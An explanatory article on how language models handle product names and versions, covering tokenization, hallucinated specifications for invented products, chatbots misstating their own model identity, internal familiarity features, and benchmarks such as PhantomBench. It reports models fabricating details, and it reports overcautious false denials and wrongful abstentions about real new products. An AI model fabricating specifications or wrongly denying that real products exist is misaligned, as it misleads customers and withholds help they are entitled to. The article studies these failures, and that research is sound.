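| IBR700 | IBR · 700 | IBR · 7 · 0 · 0 |
| claude-sonnet-4-20250514 | claude · -sonnet · - · 4 · - · 202 · 505 · 14 | claude · -sonnet · - · 4 · - · 2 · 0 · 2 · 5 · 0 · 5 · 1 · 4 |

The second step may cut the words further. Anthropic's tokenizer may also differ in detail, but *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 uses one more token for every three digits, while Google's Gemini 2.5 uses one more for every digit.

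Some of these cuts fall in odd places. The date at the end of Anthropic's identifier, 20250514, is split into 202, 505 and 14, so the middle piece joins the last digit of the year to the month. The two AMD processors at the top differ only in their first piece. A person can see that the two router names differ by a single 1, but a model that groups digits in threes splits 1700 into 170 and 0 and keeps 700 whole, so the names have no digit piece in common.

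It is less clear how much harm this does. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) tested models on dates in many formats and found that heavy fragmentation was associated with accuracy losses of up to 10 points on uncommon dates, such as historical ones. But even a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was right 89 percent of the time when asked whether an eight-digit string and a written date were the same day. Larger models reassembled the pieces earlier in their processing.

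More severe fragmentation also does not always mean worse performance. Qwen fragments dates far more severely than Llama 3 by Bhatia and colleagues' measure, yet the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on all three of their tasks. Bugbot therefore probably rejected claude-sonnet-4-20250514 because Bugbot's underlying model had no knowledge of the launch, rather than because the date was split.

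Results on arithmetic are also mixed. Bie and colleagues had models add numbers of up to 100 digits without showing their work. GPT-5 did noticeably better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that they split evenly into groups of three, which the digits of a four-digit model number never do. But models that read one digit at a time misaligned numbers more often overall, so reading digits singly does not solve the problem.

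*TokSuite* (2025) tested models on typing and scanning errors, including a zero in place of the letter O and a 1 in place of an I. One changed character can cause a tokenizer to split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, especially if the tokenizer stores whole words. Part numbers often contain these characters, and a customer copying a part number from a label can easily mix them up.

### Why near-identical names lie close together

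A model converts each token into a long list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. "7950X3D" and "9950X3D" both appear near "Ryzen 9", "cache" and "gaming", so the model tends to treat them alike. This is usually useful because it lets the model say something sensible about a new processor, but it fails when the user wants a figure that applies to only one of them.

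Spelling also affects how models compare numbers, even where tokens hide the individual digits. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, how similar the two numbers were in every pair from 0 to 999. Difference in size, measured on a roughly logarithmic scale, explained about 61 percent of the variation in the answers. Edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, explained about 21 percent. Together, the two measures explained about 73 percent.

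Each of these numbers is a single token in the models tested, so 231 and 331 have no token in common. The models had still learned that the two look alike. Telling a model to treat the numbers as integers reduced the influence of spelling but didn't remove it. Marjieh and colleagues then built a more practical task, in which a model needed a test tube with a concentration close to 331 and could choose 231 or 357. Although 357 is much closer in value, 231 differs from 331 by only one digit, and this similarity in spelling led to wrong choices.

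Neither measure suits a product identifier, because someone ordering a spare part needs the part number to match exactly. The models in this experiment are at least two generations old, and newer ones may be better at distinguishing the two senses of a number.

The same weakness affects the software that fetches documents for a chatbot. Many company chatbots find the right manual page with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers that a program can compare to find similar passages. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 such models could pick the text with the right number in it. They were right 54 percent of the time on average, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and with four-digit whole numbers they did no better than guessing. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found much the same with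 physical quantities. Two of the most downloaded models placed "2.5 kilograms" closer to "7.5 kilograms" than to "3 kilograms", apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look more alike. Among the 24 models they tested, newer and larger ones were not clearly better.

Chatbots are often right to treat a slightly wrong name as the familiar name it resembles. *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026) found that current models reliably connected misspelled names of public figures with the person meant. But a one-character difference in a product name may be a typo or may indicate a different product, and the name alone isn't enough to tell which. Two of the three models in that study, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, also claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14 to 20 percent of invented names.

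### Traces of confusion inside a model

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan et al., April 2026) looked for such mix-ups in the internal state of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's state as a combination of simpler features. It had 131,072 features, with about 30 active at a time. For each false answer, the study calculated how strongly each feature raised the probability of the wrong word and lowered that of the right one.

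Four of the highest-ranking features each accompanied a recognisable kind of error. One accompanied answers that confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein, and another accompanied swaps such as Tolkien for Rowling. The third accompanied shifted numbers, such as a year given four years too late. The fourth accompanied answers that gave the year 1993 whatever the question. For each feature, nine or ten of the ten samples that activated it most strongly had false answers.

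That purity is partly because Chen and colleagues picked these four features out of fifty for being active mainly in false answers. A better test used trivia questions from a different dataset than the one the features came from. Given one false and one true answer, a detector using 100 features rated the false one as more suspect about 80 percent of the time. The researchers did not switch the features off to see whether the errors stopped, and they did not test product names. Confusing two processors may activate the same kind of features as confusing Tesla with Edison, but nobody has shown that it does.

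### Borrowed figures: the 9950X3D before it existed

In 2023 Avram Piltch, an editor at Tom's Hardware, asked several chatbots to compare processors that did not exist yet and published the results as *Google and Bing AI Bots Hallucinate AMD 9950X3D, Nvidia RTX 5090 Ti*. He made up the names by continuing the manufacturers' numbering. AMD's best gaming processor at the time was the Ryzen 9 7950X3D and Intel's counterpart was the Core i9-13900K, so he asked about a 9950X3D and a 15900K.

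Microsoft's Bing Chat recommended the 9950X3D for gaming. Its figures for the two imaginary processors appeared to match those of the 7950X3D and the 13900K exactly, and one of its sources was the site's own comparison of those two real products. Google's Bard gave different figures, listing the 9950X3D with 32 MB of cache and a top speed of 5 GHz, although the existing 7950X3D already had 128 MB and 5.7 GHz. ChatGPT declined to answer each time, saying that its training data ended in 2021 and did not include these products.

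Bing and ChatGPT could both use GPT-4, so the model alone does not explain the difference. The real processors were also newer than the 2021 cutoff that ChatGPT gave. Unless Microsoft had a version with later training data, Bing must have taken the real processors' figures, which were accurate, from the web and attached them to the names in the question. It also did this with phones. When asked to compare an iPhone 18 with a Galaxy S27, it answered as if both existed, giving accurate figures for the models then on sale and citing three articles about them.

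A model can make a similar substitution when it answers from memory. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a false answer often arises when one part of the question has a much stronger association than the rest. In this case, "Ryzen 9" and "X3D" would steer the model towards the figures for the processor that most reviews discuss, and the one unfamiliar digit would have little influence. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes how popular facts suppress less popular ones. In its experiments, the rate of such errors rose by roughly the same amount each time the popular fact's relative popularity doubled. The rate also rose with model size, so using a larger model does not necessarily prevent these errors.

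AMD later released a real Ryzen 9 9950X3D, so a flat statement that no such processor exists was correct in 2023 but is now false. ChatGPT's answer has held up better because it described the limits of its training data and made no claim about AMD's products. Bing's answer would still be wrong because it gave the older processor's figures.

### A router with one digit missing

In a second test from 2023, reported in *Observations on LLMs for Telecom Domain*, Soman and Ranjani questioned four chatbots about Cradlepoint routers. They asked for the power consumption of the IBR1700, which exists, and then of the IBR700, an invented model with a similar name. They told the chatbots to use only Cradlepoint's website and to say "I do not know" where necessary.

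GPT-3.5 and Bard answered the question about the IBR700 without indicating that anything was wrong. GPT-4 identified the product name as incorrect and offered information on the IBR600C, another router. A chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA answered that it had no information because its training data ended in September 2021. This was a good answer, but the reason given is doubtful because Soman and Ranjani list March 2023 as the end of its data. The chatbot may have been repeating ChatGPT's cutoff, as may the later models that also gave September 2021.

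Soman and Ranjani suggest that the models failed because they work with tokens and lack information about individual characters. The table above makes that plausible, since the tokens 170 and 0 look nothing like 700. But GPT-4 also worked with tokens, and it caught the error. The chatbots were also bad at Cradlepoint's specifications in general. All four gave a wrong range of operating conditions for the IBR900, a real router with an unambiguous name, so they may have invented figures for the imaginary router without confusing any names.

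The test had one question per product, and the models are long out of date. The same chatbots coped well with most typing errors, and all of them understood "let bands" as LTE bands, the radio frequencies of 4G networks. A chatbot can use context to correct a misspelled ordinary word, but it can't tell from a question about power consumption whether the writer meant 700 or 1700.

People make the same mistakes. Soman and Ranjani write IBR700 in a table of questions but IBR1700 in a diagram of the same conversation, and Tom's Hardware in one place calls the nonexistent AMD processor the 9550X3D. Text like this ends up in training data, where it may make a language model more likely to treat similar product numbers as interchangeable.

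### Naming schemes that break the pattern

A model can partly make up for missing knowledge by continuing a series. If its training data ends with version 18, it can infer that version 19 is the next release. This works as long as the manufacturer keeps to its numbering pattern.

In 2025, Apple went from iOS 18 straight to iOS 26 and renumbered Xcode from 16 to 26. The number 26 looks like an error to a model trained before the announcement, which would explain why Bugbot objected to both version numbers. If Apple had called the release iOS 19, the same model might well have accepted the name, even with nothing about the launch in its training data.

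Anthropic changed the word order in its model names between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and Bugbot also flagged the new order. Later identifiers such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101 are also ambiguous, because the hyphen between 4 and 5 stands for a decimal point, while the identical hyphen after the 5 separates the version from the date.

Sometimes two different parts share a name. Nvidia gives the same model number to a desktop graphics card and to a laptop chip that is slower and often has less memory. A chatbot that reads the model number correctly can still give a figure for the wrong part, so it has to ask which type of computer the customer has.

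A suffix of a few characters can mark a different product. In AMD's range, "X3D" indicates an extra layer of cache memory, so the 7950X and the 7950X3D are separate processors. Cradlepoint sold both a 1200M and a 1200M-B modem, and Soman and Ranjani asked about the radio bands of each. Bard, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same incorrect answer for both, so the test can't show whether the models distinguished between the two names.

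### When a chatbot gets its own name wrong

Chatbots' most visible mistakes about product names involve their own. In 2025, Cursor users who had selected Claude Sonnet 4 asked the model what it was, and it answered "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". *Strange name of the model Claude Sonnet 4*, by Alexander_Radchenko, describes a reply in which the model said it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running as the "Claude Sonnet 4" version.

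In the forum thread *Model Discrepancy*, Cursor's staff explained that Claude 4's training data contained many mentions of Claude 3.5 as the latest model and none of Claude 4, so the older name was the most likely answer. Cursor therefore states the name in the system prompt, but the model does not always accept it. In another reply in the same thread, the model acknowledged that the prompt named Claude Sonnet 4 but wrongly added, "there is no Claude Sonnet 4 as far as I know."

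Many users suspected instead that Cursor was charging for the new model and running a cheaper one. The user who opened the August 2025 complaint *WTH, Bad Cursor! Wrong Model is Provided* found the replies worse than expected, asked the model its name and took the answer as confirmation. Others reported a sharp drop in the quality of their code over the same weeks. One had planned to buy Cursor's $200 subscription but bought Anthropic's instead. He wrote that assurances were not enough and that users were "demanding a mechanism."

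Staff replied that Cursor always uses the model a customer selects. They also blamed a missing system prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that Cursor does supply the name. That leaves older training data as the main explanation. In a later thread, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, staff said that users had seen the same misnaming when using Anthropic's API without Cursor. One of the critics in *Model Discrepancy* reported the opposite, saying they had asked more than ten times through Anthropic's own channels and always got the right name. Different system prompts could explain both results.

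The same argument arose over Google's code editor Antigravity, which also offers Anthropic's models. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user who saw Opus 4.5 call itself Sonnet 4 there in January 2026 raised two good objections to the standard explanation. The model had given the full identifier, claude-sonnet-4-20250514, which looked to him like data from the running system, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named itself correctly in the same editor.

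The first objection is weaker than it seems, because the identifier had been public since May 2025 and programmers had copied it into code and forum posts, where Opus 4.5 could have learned it. The second is harder to answer. Anthropic may have taught one model its name more thoroughly than the other, but neither company confirmed that. Google's staff called the behaviour expected and said that the editor strictly enforces the selection in its menu. A staff member who tried the same question got the answer "I'm Antigravity."

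If the older name is the most probable continuation, the model will produce it for everyone who asks. Other users overlooked this when they argued that a hallucination should vary, whereas these answers kept repeating. The answers do change when the conversation changes. One participant in *WTH, Bad Cursor! Wrong Model is Provided* started a chat with GPT-5 and then let Cursor choose the model, which went on calling itself GPT-5. Later he got the name "Claude-4o-mini", which mixes the products of two companies.

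More systematic tests also suggest that models tend to get their family right and their version wrong. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) put identity questions to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models named the correct family in 314 of 320 trials and never the exact model. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with trick questions, such as riddles with the identity question hidden inside. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus directly claimed a false identity in 74 percent of conversations, and its successor did so in 14 percent. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi fell from 61 percent in version K2.5 to 11 percent in K2.6. Because the models were under deliberate pressure, these rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but the declines suggest that developers can train much of the problem away. It had not disappeared by the time of Claude Opus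 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A subscriber complained in *[Bug] Paying $250/month for Ultra* that these models called themselves Sonnet and Gemini 1.5.

The name a model gives is therefore poor evidence of whether the operator has swapped it for another, because the genuine model often gives a wrong name and an operator can put any name in the system prompt. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested both points and found that asking a model for its identity cannot reliably separate variants within one family. Models correctly answered questions about technical details such as their size less than 5 percent of the time. Asking is somewhat more useful for telling families apart, if nobody has instructed the model to lie.

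None of this proves that Cursor and Google never substituted a model. The denials come from the companies themselves, and customers had little to check them against. In *How can we verify which model Antigravity actually used*, Greg_Dogum asked for a label on each response, and Google's staff confirmed that the editor did not display one. Cursor asked users for the request ID of a bad answer, but only the company can use that ID to look up the answer.

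Outsiders can test a service by sending it chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of the model it claims to run. *CertClaim* (2026) describes several such methods, including one that identifies a model by the wrong answers it consistently gives at the edge of its knowledge. But most of the methods compare the service with a single standard set-up, so a provider that has only rewritten its system prompt can look like one that has swapped the model.

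## How a model judges whether a product exists

Without a search, a language model can judge only from memory whether a product exists. Models have an internal signal for how familiar a name is, and it separates well-documented names from unfamiliar ones quite reliably. But the signal alone can't distinguish a phone that was never made from one that went on sale after the training data ended, because both are unfamiliar.

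### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete facts about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

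They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the model's state at the last token of each name into features. For each feature, they calculated the difference between how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types, so that a feature that responded only to basketball players would rank low. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on real names such as LeBron James, and another on made-up ones such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

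To see whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened them while the assistant version of the model was answering, a technique called steering. With the "unknown" feature strengthened, the smaller Gemma 2 declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature had the opposite effect, but a weaker one. The model had declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but made up an answer after the change.

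The autoencoders came from the version of Gemma without post-training, so the signal seems to develop during pretraining on text prediction. Post-training then apparently links the signal to declining to answer.

The most relevant result for products comes from a side test with 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Although the songs were real, the "unknown" features became active more often and the "known" features less often. A newly launched phone would presumably have the same effect, unless rumours had already made its name familiar.

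### Declining by default

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread. A group of features labelled "can't answer" appears to be active by default when a user asks a question. If the question contains a familiar name, "known entity" features suppress this group and the model answers. Haiku answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but responded with an apology that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure named Michael Batkin. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features, it answered that Batkin played a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

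The mechanism can misfire when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, explains that once a model has started to answer, it goes on to produce something plausible.

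Something similar may have happened when ChatGPT told Mat Gallagher that the iPhone 16 was "expected in Fall 2024". Rumours had probably made the name familiar enough to trigger an answer, even though the model had no information about the launch. Nobody has examined ChatGPT's internal features during such a conversation, so this is conjecture.

The "can't answer" features are active both when the assistant lacks information and when it disputes the premise of a question. The same internal signal may therefore lead to both "I have no information about this phone" and "this phone does not exist", although these mean very different things to a customer.

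### How much the signal controls the answer

Later studies confirm that the signal exists but cast doubt on how much any single feature controls the answer. Anthropic's researchers had already needed interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity, and turning up the "unknown name" features did not stop Haiku from answering the question about Michael Jordan. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) retested the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in the smaller Gemma 2. The original steering still raised the share of questions about unknown names that the model declined to answer, from 33 to 79 percent. But when they set the "unknown" feature to a high value that it reaches on ordinary questions, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

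Che and Li also paired questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones, then copied the feature's value from the unknown-name question to the known-name question. This reproduced about 12 percent of the difference in how often the model declined to answer the two kinds of question, again within the range of chance.

Another of their tests used two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Gemma's accuracy was 11 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the model's entire state at the name recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none. Familiarity therefore seems to involve much more of the model's state than one feature. The test also shows that a model can have information about a product and still fail to answer a question about it because the user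 typed a less common name.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) reports a similar gap in the same small model. A simple classifier perfectly separated 50 questions about fake things from 50 about real ones by reading the model's state. Yet steering the model along the average difference between the two groups made it fabricate more answers. Many of the fakes, such as the country of Norlandia, sound invented, so the perfect score probably overstates how well the signal would work on part numbers. But the classifier also separated common real names from obscure ones almost perfectly, which suggests the signal tracks how well the model knows a name.

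The link between signal and behaviour was much stronger in one newer model. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. In every model family, the model's state at the end of the question, before it began to answer, separated the real names from the invented ones. In a smaller experiment, Brzezinka steered Google's Gemma 4 12B along a single direction. Steering one way raised the share of questions about well-known names that the model declined to answer from 24 to 100 percent, and steering the other way cut the share for unknown names from 73 percent to zero.

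Gemma 4 12B was also the only model in the study that declined questions without being instructed to. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B had the signal for unfamiliar names too, but it answered every question and was right only 16 percent of the time even on the most popular tenth of the names. A model can therefore detect an unfamiliar name and still answer, and developers can change how it responds to such names without changing its ability to detect them.

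In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why models answer despite the signal. They gave ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a mix of answerable questions and questions with no available answer. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's scores for the best opening of an answer and the best opening of an abstention. On average, the answer scored higher on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the model that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

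### From "no record" to "does not exist"

Suppose the signal works perfectly and shows that a name is missing from the model's memory. The probability that the product is real can then be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It depends on *p*, the chance that a name a user gives is real, and *u*, the share of real products missing from the model's memory. Assume for now that invented names are always unknown to the model.

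A name can be unknown in two ways. It can be real but missing from memory, with probability *pu*, or it can be invented, with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that an unknown name is real is the first of these divided by their sum:

P(real | unknown) = *pu* / (*pu* + 1 − *p*)

As an illustration, suppose that 950 of every 1,000 product names that users type are real and 50 are invented or wrong, so *p* = 0.95. Shortly before its training data ends, a model might lack only 2 percent of the real names, or 19. It would then fail to recognise 69 names, the 19 real ones and the 50 that are not. The chance that an unrecognised name is real would be about 0.28, so the model would be right nearly three times out of four if it said that the product does not exist.

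A year or more later, the same model might not know 40 percent of the real products that people ask about. It would then fail to recognise 430 names, of which 380 are real. The chance that an unrecognised name is real would have risen to about 88 percent, so denying that the product exists would be wrong that often, even though the model has not changed.

The balance tips when *u* equals (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is about 5 percent here. A model may pass that point quite soon after its cutoff, because *u* is a share of the products people ask about, and people ask a lot about new ones. The value of *p* also matters, and it varies with the situation:

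| Chance that the name is real (*p*) | 2% missing from memory | 10% missing | 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, such as names from a rumour site | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.95, such as names from ordinary shoppers | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 0.999, such as versions already running on a user's machine | 0.95 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The bottom row applies to many of the worst false denials. Gallagher told ChatGPT that he had reviewed the iPhone 16 Pro, which is strong evidence that the phone exists. Bugbot found the version number of Xcode 26.0.1 in the project's own files. Evidence like this makes the product very likely to be real even for a model with fresh training data, so old data only partly explains the wrong answers, and the models also gave too little weight to the evidence they had.

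No chatbot is known to do this calculation when it answers. More likely, it has learned a habit of denying that unfamiliar products exist. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google trained Gemma 2 on examples that encourage it to decline questions, in order to reduce hallucinations. If developers write such examples around the time of the training cutoff, most of the unfamiliar names in them will be invented, and a flat denial will usually be right. The model keeps the habit later, when most unfamiliar names are real.

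A model that kept track of time could correct for this by assuming a larger *u* as the months pass, but one that assumes it is still the last month of its training data would keep using 2 percent. Putting today's date in the system prompt should help, but the Stanford study of the current year found that models can state the right date without applying it consistently.

Some invented names look familiar to a model, contrary to the assumption that all of them are unknown. The 9950X3D probably looked familiar to chatbots before AMD made it, because it resembled a real processor. If a share *f* of invented names looks familiar, the 1 − *p* in the denominator becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). With *f* at 0.3, the first result rises from 0.28 to 0.35, so names that remain unknown are somewhat more likely to be real. The model treats the familiar-looking invented names as known and describes them.

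### PhantomBench: asking about things that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured how often models accept invented names. They broke up real terms and named entities from medicine, science, law, events and creative works, then recombined the pieces. This gave 36,901 terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and 25,510 entities, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They discarded every candidate that appeared in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents. None of the categories covers consumer products or software versions.

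For each name, models were asked whether the thing exists, what the name means, and when and where the thing originated or took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply was an abstention. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that were not abstentions, since any description of a thing that does not exist is invented.

Six widely used open models answered questions about the whole set. Their average hallucination rate was 33.4 percent on questions about what a name means and 16.2 percent on questions about whether the thing exists. The first kind of question assumes that the thing exists, as do most questions about products, such as how much power a router uses.

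The six models differed enormously. Averaged over all questions, the rate was 7.3 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3 percent for Google's Gemma 3 12B. Jung and Gonen tested other models, for a total of 23, on smaller subsets. On a subset of about 1,000 invented terms, some models had very low rates when asked about existence and still described the same terms when asked what they meant:

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
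|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (medium reasoning, finished replies only) | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

The larger Llama did worse than the smaller one on the meaning question, so greater size does not reliably fix the problem. Gemini 3.6 Flash is much newer than most of the other models, but it still described about two in five invented terms. The gap between the columns suggests that having a model answer the existence question before the user's question could be a simple safeguard. The study asked these questions separately, so it does not show how well the two-step version would work. The first step could also make a model wrongly deny that a product exists if the product is newer than its training data.

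A reply that counts as an abstention can still contain invented facts. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such replies by hand and found false or made-up information in 11. For example, when asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B responded that no such event was well documented, but then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

The benchmark itself treats a name as non-existent if Dolma has no record of it. Dolma's text ends in 2023, so some of the names could have come into use since. A web search on a subset flagged 4.6 percent as existing, and removing these did not change the findings. Inferring non-existence from a missing record works here because the names come from shuffling word parts, which rarely produces the name of a real thing, so *p* in the formula is close to zero. The same inference fails for a shopper's questions, where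 *p* is close to one.

### Teaching a model to doubt unfamiliar names

The PhantomBench results suggest caution about the obvious remedy for false acceptance, which is to train models to doubt names they do not recognise. Jung and Gonen also asked models about real things, both common (at least 500 mentions in Dolma) and rare (at most 15). Most models abstained much more on invented names than on common real ones, as they should. But the three that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more than other models on common real ones, so their high abstention on invented names may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

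Models also treated rare real things much like invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare names, but only at 0.31 with those for common names. A new product is rare in the training data, so a model that has learned to abstain from questions about invented products will probably abstain from questions about new ones too.

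Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, produced the trade-off directly. They compared Qwen3-4B's internal state on questions about real things with its state on matching questions about fictional ones, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the non-existent *Starlight Reverie*. Steering the model along the difference made it abstain more on the fictional questions but, at some layers, also on questions it could answer. Steering is cruder than training, so a developer may achieve a better trade-off, but the side effect is what one would predict from the benchmark.

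The illustrative 1,000 questions show that denying every unknown name produces more errors as a model ages. A model that does this correctly rejects all 50 invented names, but it also makes 19 false denials near the cutoff and 380 a year or more later. A model that accepts every unknown name makes no false denials, but it has nothing in memory about any of these products. It makes up details for the 50 invented ones and guesses at the specifications of the 380 real ones, so many of its answers about real products will contain wrong figures. The reply "I have no record of it" is true in all 430 cases.

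Training can also make a model too likely to judge that invented things are real. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained assistant models on synthetic documents that mentioned invented companies and other entities, then asked them whether various names were real or fictional. Qwen3-14B rated the entities from the documents as real, as intended. But it also gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53 percent chance of being real, up from 3 percent. The average gap between its scores for real names and for unrelated made-up ones shrank from 87 points to 31.

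A company might want to use the same technique to teach an existing chatbot about this year's products. The study's documents made false claims, and nobody has shown that accurate product pages would do the same damage, but it would be worth testing the updated chatbot on invented products before release. The order of training also mattered. When Nutter and colleagues trained the version of the model without post-training and then added the resulting change in weights to the assistant, the gap shrank only to 70 points.

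Better use of the internal signals can partly ease the trade-off. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the parts of each model that influence whether it answers or abstains. The classifier was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference and cut wrongful abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Galeone and colleagues found a steering direction that made Gemma 2 decline 73 percent of questions about obviously invented names and 60 percent about plausible ones, while affecting only 1.8 percent of questions about real things.

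These gains come from making better use of information the model already has, so they should help most with products in its memory and can't do much for products released after the cutoff. Even a perfect detector would report "unknown" for both the new phone and the imaginary one. Only evidence from outside the model's memory of the product could separate them, such as a name that fits the maker's numbering, a user's statement that they own the device, or a current date late enough for the product to have launched since the cutoff. A search, if the chatbot can run one, is usually better than any of these.

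### Three different answers

A chatbot that does not recognise a product can say that the product does not exist, that it has no record of the product, or that the product may have appeared after its training. The first answer is a claim about the world, and it is reasonable when the model would almost certainly know the product if it were real. An iPhone that Apple sold in 2015 should have ten years of reviews and repair guides, so if the model knows of none, that is strong evidence that the phone does not exist. A circuit board from 2015 may have only one data sheet, so a model's failure to recognise it is weak evidence that it does not exist.

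"I have no record of it" describes the model's memory, so it stays true as the model ages, provided the model has recalled what it can. But recall can fail. Gemma did worse with BFP4F than with the game's full name, and GPT-5 often picked the correct financial figure after saying that it did not know. The answer also doesn't help the customer much unless it suggests where to look.

Adding "It may have appeared after my training" gives the customer a likely reason why the model doesn't recognise the product, and suggests checking a current source. ChatGPT gave roughly this answer about the 9950X3D in 2023. The answer suits a product that looks like the next in a series, but it would be misleading about the imaginary iPhone from 2015. After saying this, the model must still not describe the product.

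Models may well be able to distinguish disbelief from suspended judgement. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of 12 models to sort statements into true, false and neither, which they interpret as belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. The statements were about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions, so the study does not test whether models suspend judgement about an unfamiliar phone.

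Current tests do little to encourage chatbots to distinguish products that don't exist from products they don't know about. PhantomBench counts "there is no such thing" and "I don't know of it" equally as abstentions. Che and Li's labels also group rejecting a name as invalid with admitting uncertainty. This is fine when every unknown name is invented, but a developer who tuned a chatbot on such scores could make false denials more common without noticing. Scoring rules that reward guessing could add to the problem. A better test would mix invented products with real ones launched after the model's training cutoff and count denials of the real ones as errors.

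A chatbot can also be useful without claiming to know the product. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) proposes that a model should fall back on a vaguer statement that is still true, as when someone who can't remember a cyclist's home town says that he is Australian. The Pythia models tested in the paper carried information about whether a name was real but still gave specific answers for invented ones. Those models have had no post-training, so chatbots may do better. If asked about an unfamiliar Ryzen 9 with "X3D" in its name, a chatbot could say that AMD uses that suffix for processors with extra cache, that it has no figures for this one, and that AMD's product page would have them.

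## Why training and scoring favour a confident answer

A chatbot could give an answer like that about any product it does not recognise, but many chatbots describe the product anyway or deny that it exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give two reasons for this. Training on text prediction makes some false statements unavoidable, and developers then compare models using tests on which a guess scores better than saying "I don't know". Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

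In their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the day and month of Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

### From writing statements to judging them

The first half of the argument concerns a base model, one without post-training. Kalai and colleagues show that it will produce falsehoods even if everything in its training data is true. They do this by linking the task of writing statements to the simpler task of judging whether they are true.

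In the judging task, which they call Is-It-Valid, a program labels statements as valid or as errors. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training data, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It labels a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The result is a lower bound on how often the model writes something false:

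err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false.
- err_iiv is the share of statements it labels wrongly in the judging task.
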